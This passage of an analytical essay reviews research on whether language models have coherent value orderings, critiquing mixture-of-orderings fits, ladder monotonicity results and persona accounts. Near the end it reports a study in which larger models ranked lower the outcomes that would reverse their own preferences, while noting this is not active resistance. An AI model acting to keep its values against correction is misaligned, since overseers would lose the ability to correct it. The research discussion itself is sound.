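Eight of the 28 fits produced a single ordering, even though the transitivity test had rejected a single ordering in all eight cases. Something other than a mixture of orderings must have caused those transitivity violations, possibly unequal noise or label bias. Both may also contribute to the violations in the other 20.

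Several orderings don't necessarily mean several sets of values, either. Olmo 3 has an effective number of 4.86 orderings for city populations, where only one ranking is correct. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranks Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion" and reserve the term "value pluralism" for the moral and aesthetic tasks, but the fits look the same in both cases. They acknowledge that nobody has independently validated the orderings.

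The best evidence for the mixture is again that, with a fifth of the pairs held out at a time, it usually predicted the missing win rates as well as or better than a single Bradley-Terry model. A bias towards particular letters couldn't produce that gain, because the letters differ from pair to pair. The gains were largest for the Moral Machine and half-lives. The paper attributes the small gains on jokes and cities to fits that are close to a single ordering, but its own numbers average 2.0 and 2.3 on those tasks, compared with 2.4 for half-lives. It also doesn't test the mixture against the obvious alternative, a single ordering with separate noise for each item.

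A more direct test would ask several questions in one conversation. If a model settles on a ranking at the start, its answers within a conversation should fit together better than answers from separate ones. (It might also just be matching its earlier replies, so the tester would have to hide or vary those.)

All seven models had been through post-training, so the study can't test the suggestion by Chawla and colleagues that the orderings come from many authors and annotators. Comparing DeepSeek-R1 14B with Qwen 2.5 14B comes close to a useful comparison. DeepSeek-R1 14B is a distilled reasoning model built on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, probably the same base as Qwen 2.5 14B, although the paper doesn't confirm this. The two have similar effective numbers on every task except the Moral Machine, where the Qwen fit converged poorly. A shared base could explain the similarity, but similar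 effective numbers don't imply similar orderings. Any difference between the two models could come from their post-training or from the fact that only the DeepSeek model reasons before it answers.

### Where improved options cause trouble

In the ladder study, orderings broke down more often on personal freedom and religion than on life and species. With reasoning off, strict monotonicity averaged 38% on ladders about personal freedom, 40% on religion, and 68% on life and species. With reasoning on, the averages were 39%, 43% and 89%. Ajayi and colleagues point out that people disagree about religion and freedom but largely agree that life is worth saving. They think the models may be faithfully reproducing the contradictions in their training data, and they rule out simple noise because it would affect all subjects equally.

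But noise need not affect all subjects equally. If saving a species beats nearly every comparison statement at every tier, its curves stay flat near 1 and pass. An outcome about personal freedom may be close in value to the statements it is compared with, so its win rates fall in the middle, where small fluctuations show up as dips. The share of flat curves in each category would help separate these explanations. If authors all agree which end of the ladder is better, their disagreement about other things can't produce a dip by itself.

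The three categories also contain only eight ladders in total. The 29 ladders on American politics would allow a better test. People could rate how disputed each ladder is, and a tester could then exclude the flat curves and check whether the dips occur on the more disputed ladders.

### What each view of model values gets right

Mazeika and colleagues hold that models have value systems in a meaningful sense and don't just repeat the biases in their training data. The held-out predictions and the stability across languages support this view. Many models also value lotteries at close to their expected utility, which a loose collection of biases would be unlikely to produce. The evidence is weakest on whether models act on these values, and the politician experiment shows how much of the ordering depends on the character the model is playing.

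On the role-play view, a model has no identity of its own and can produce a vast number of characters. Ajayi and colleagues attribute this view to Murray Shanahan and his colleagues, who set it out in 2023. Coherent answers don't refute it, because a well-written character has consistent preferences too. A set of preferences would count against the view if it persisted when the character changed and included more than the preferences almost any character would share, such as a dislike of asteroid strikes.

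The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues also starts from many characters but gives one of them, the assistant, a special status after post-training. This explains why GPT-4o's ordering persists through a coding session and why a single sentence can still replace it. It also suggests that values should change together, so tuning that weakens a model's preference for honesty should shift its other preferences towards those of a dishonest character. Tuning a model on one subject and measuring the rest of its ordering would test this.

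If Chawla and colleagues are right, an average over many answers hides what individual users encounter. Each user gets one sampled answer, which may come from a minority ranking, so a model can look stable in a test and still treat two people with the same dilemma differently. The human data make the idea plausible. The mixture assigned 59% of people's Moral Machine judgements to an ordering that protects children and pregnant women, and 26% to one that protects doctors and executives. Those judgements came from many different people, however, while a language model's separate rankings remain a statistical description of its answers.

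Ajayi and colleagues prefer to describe models' preferences as "inherited distributional regularity", meaning that they are coherent only where the training text is uniform. They would take emergent values more seriously if a model reached nearly 100% strict monotonicity in every category. That bar may be too high, since nobody has measured how people do on the same ladders. Inherited preferences can also be stable, since people inherit much of their morality from their parents and keep it for life.

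### Whose ordering it would be

If the ordering comes from pre-training, it summarizes what many writers seem to value, weighted by how much they wrote. No developer chose it, and models from different companies should share much of it, which fits the convergence Mazeika and colleagues found among larger models. It would be hard to remove completely, because the model learns much of what it knows from the same text, but later training could still hide it on particular subjects.

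A little fine-tuning may be enough to cover up a model's existing preferences. Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B play six citizens for each question, with profiles drawn from American census data, and recorded their votes between two outcomes. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 of these questions. On questions it had not seen, the smaller model's agreement with the majority vote rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Those questions appear to reuse the same outcomes, so the result doesn't show that the change would extend to new outcomes. In open-ended questions, the model chose its highest-utility option 30.0% of the time, down from 36.6%.

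In a separate test, larger models gave lower rankings to outcomes that involved reversing their own strong preferences. This is a preference about a described future, and it gives a model no way to block an update to its weights. Mazeika and colleagues say the result doesn't show that current models actively resist change.

If post-training creates the ordering, the ordering belongs to the assistant character, and the developer is responsible for it in a way that no author of web text could be. Two models with the same base could then rank people or policies quite differently, and each new release might bring new values. The two Gemma models are consistent with this, since their overall Moral Machine rankings correlate at only 0.06, but they also differ in size and pre-training, so comparing them can't isolate the cause. Such an ordering would be fairly easy to change on purpose, and the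 experiments with later fine-tuning suggest it would also be easy to damage by accident.

An ordering that exists only in written reasoning would come from whatever rule the model applies in that conversation. The user would be partly responsible for it, because a remark about storage space could lead the model to prefer the $10 to the horse. It would be the easiest kind to change, since a new argument would be enough. If the written reasoning determines the choice, it would also be the easiest to inspect, because anyone could read the rule and object to it.
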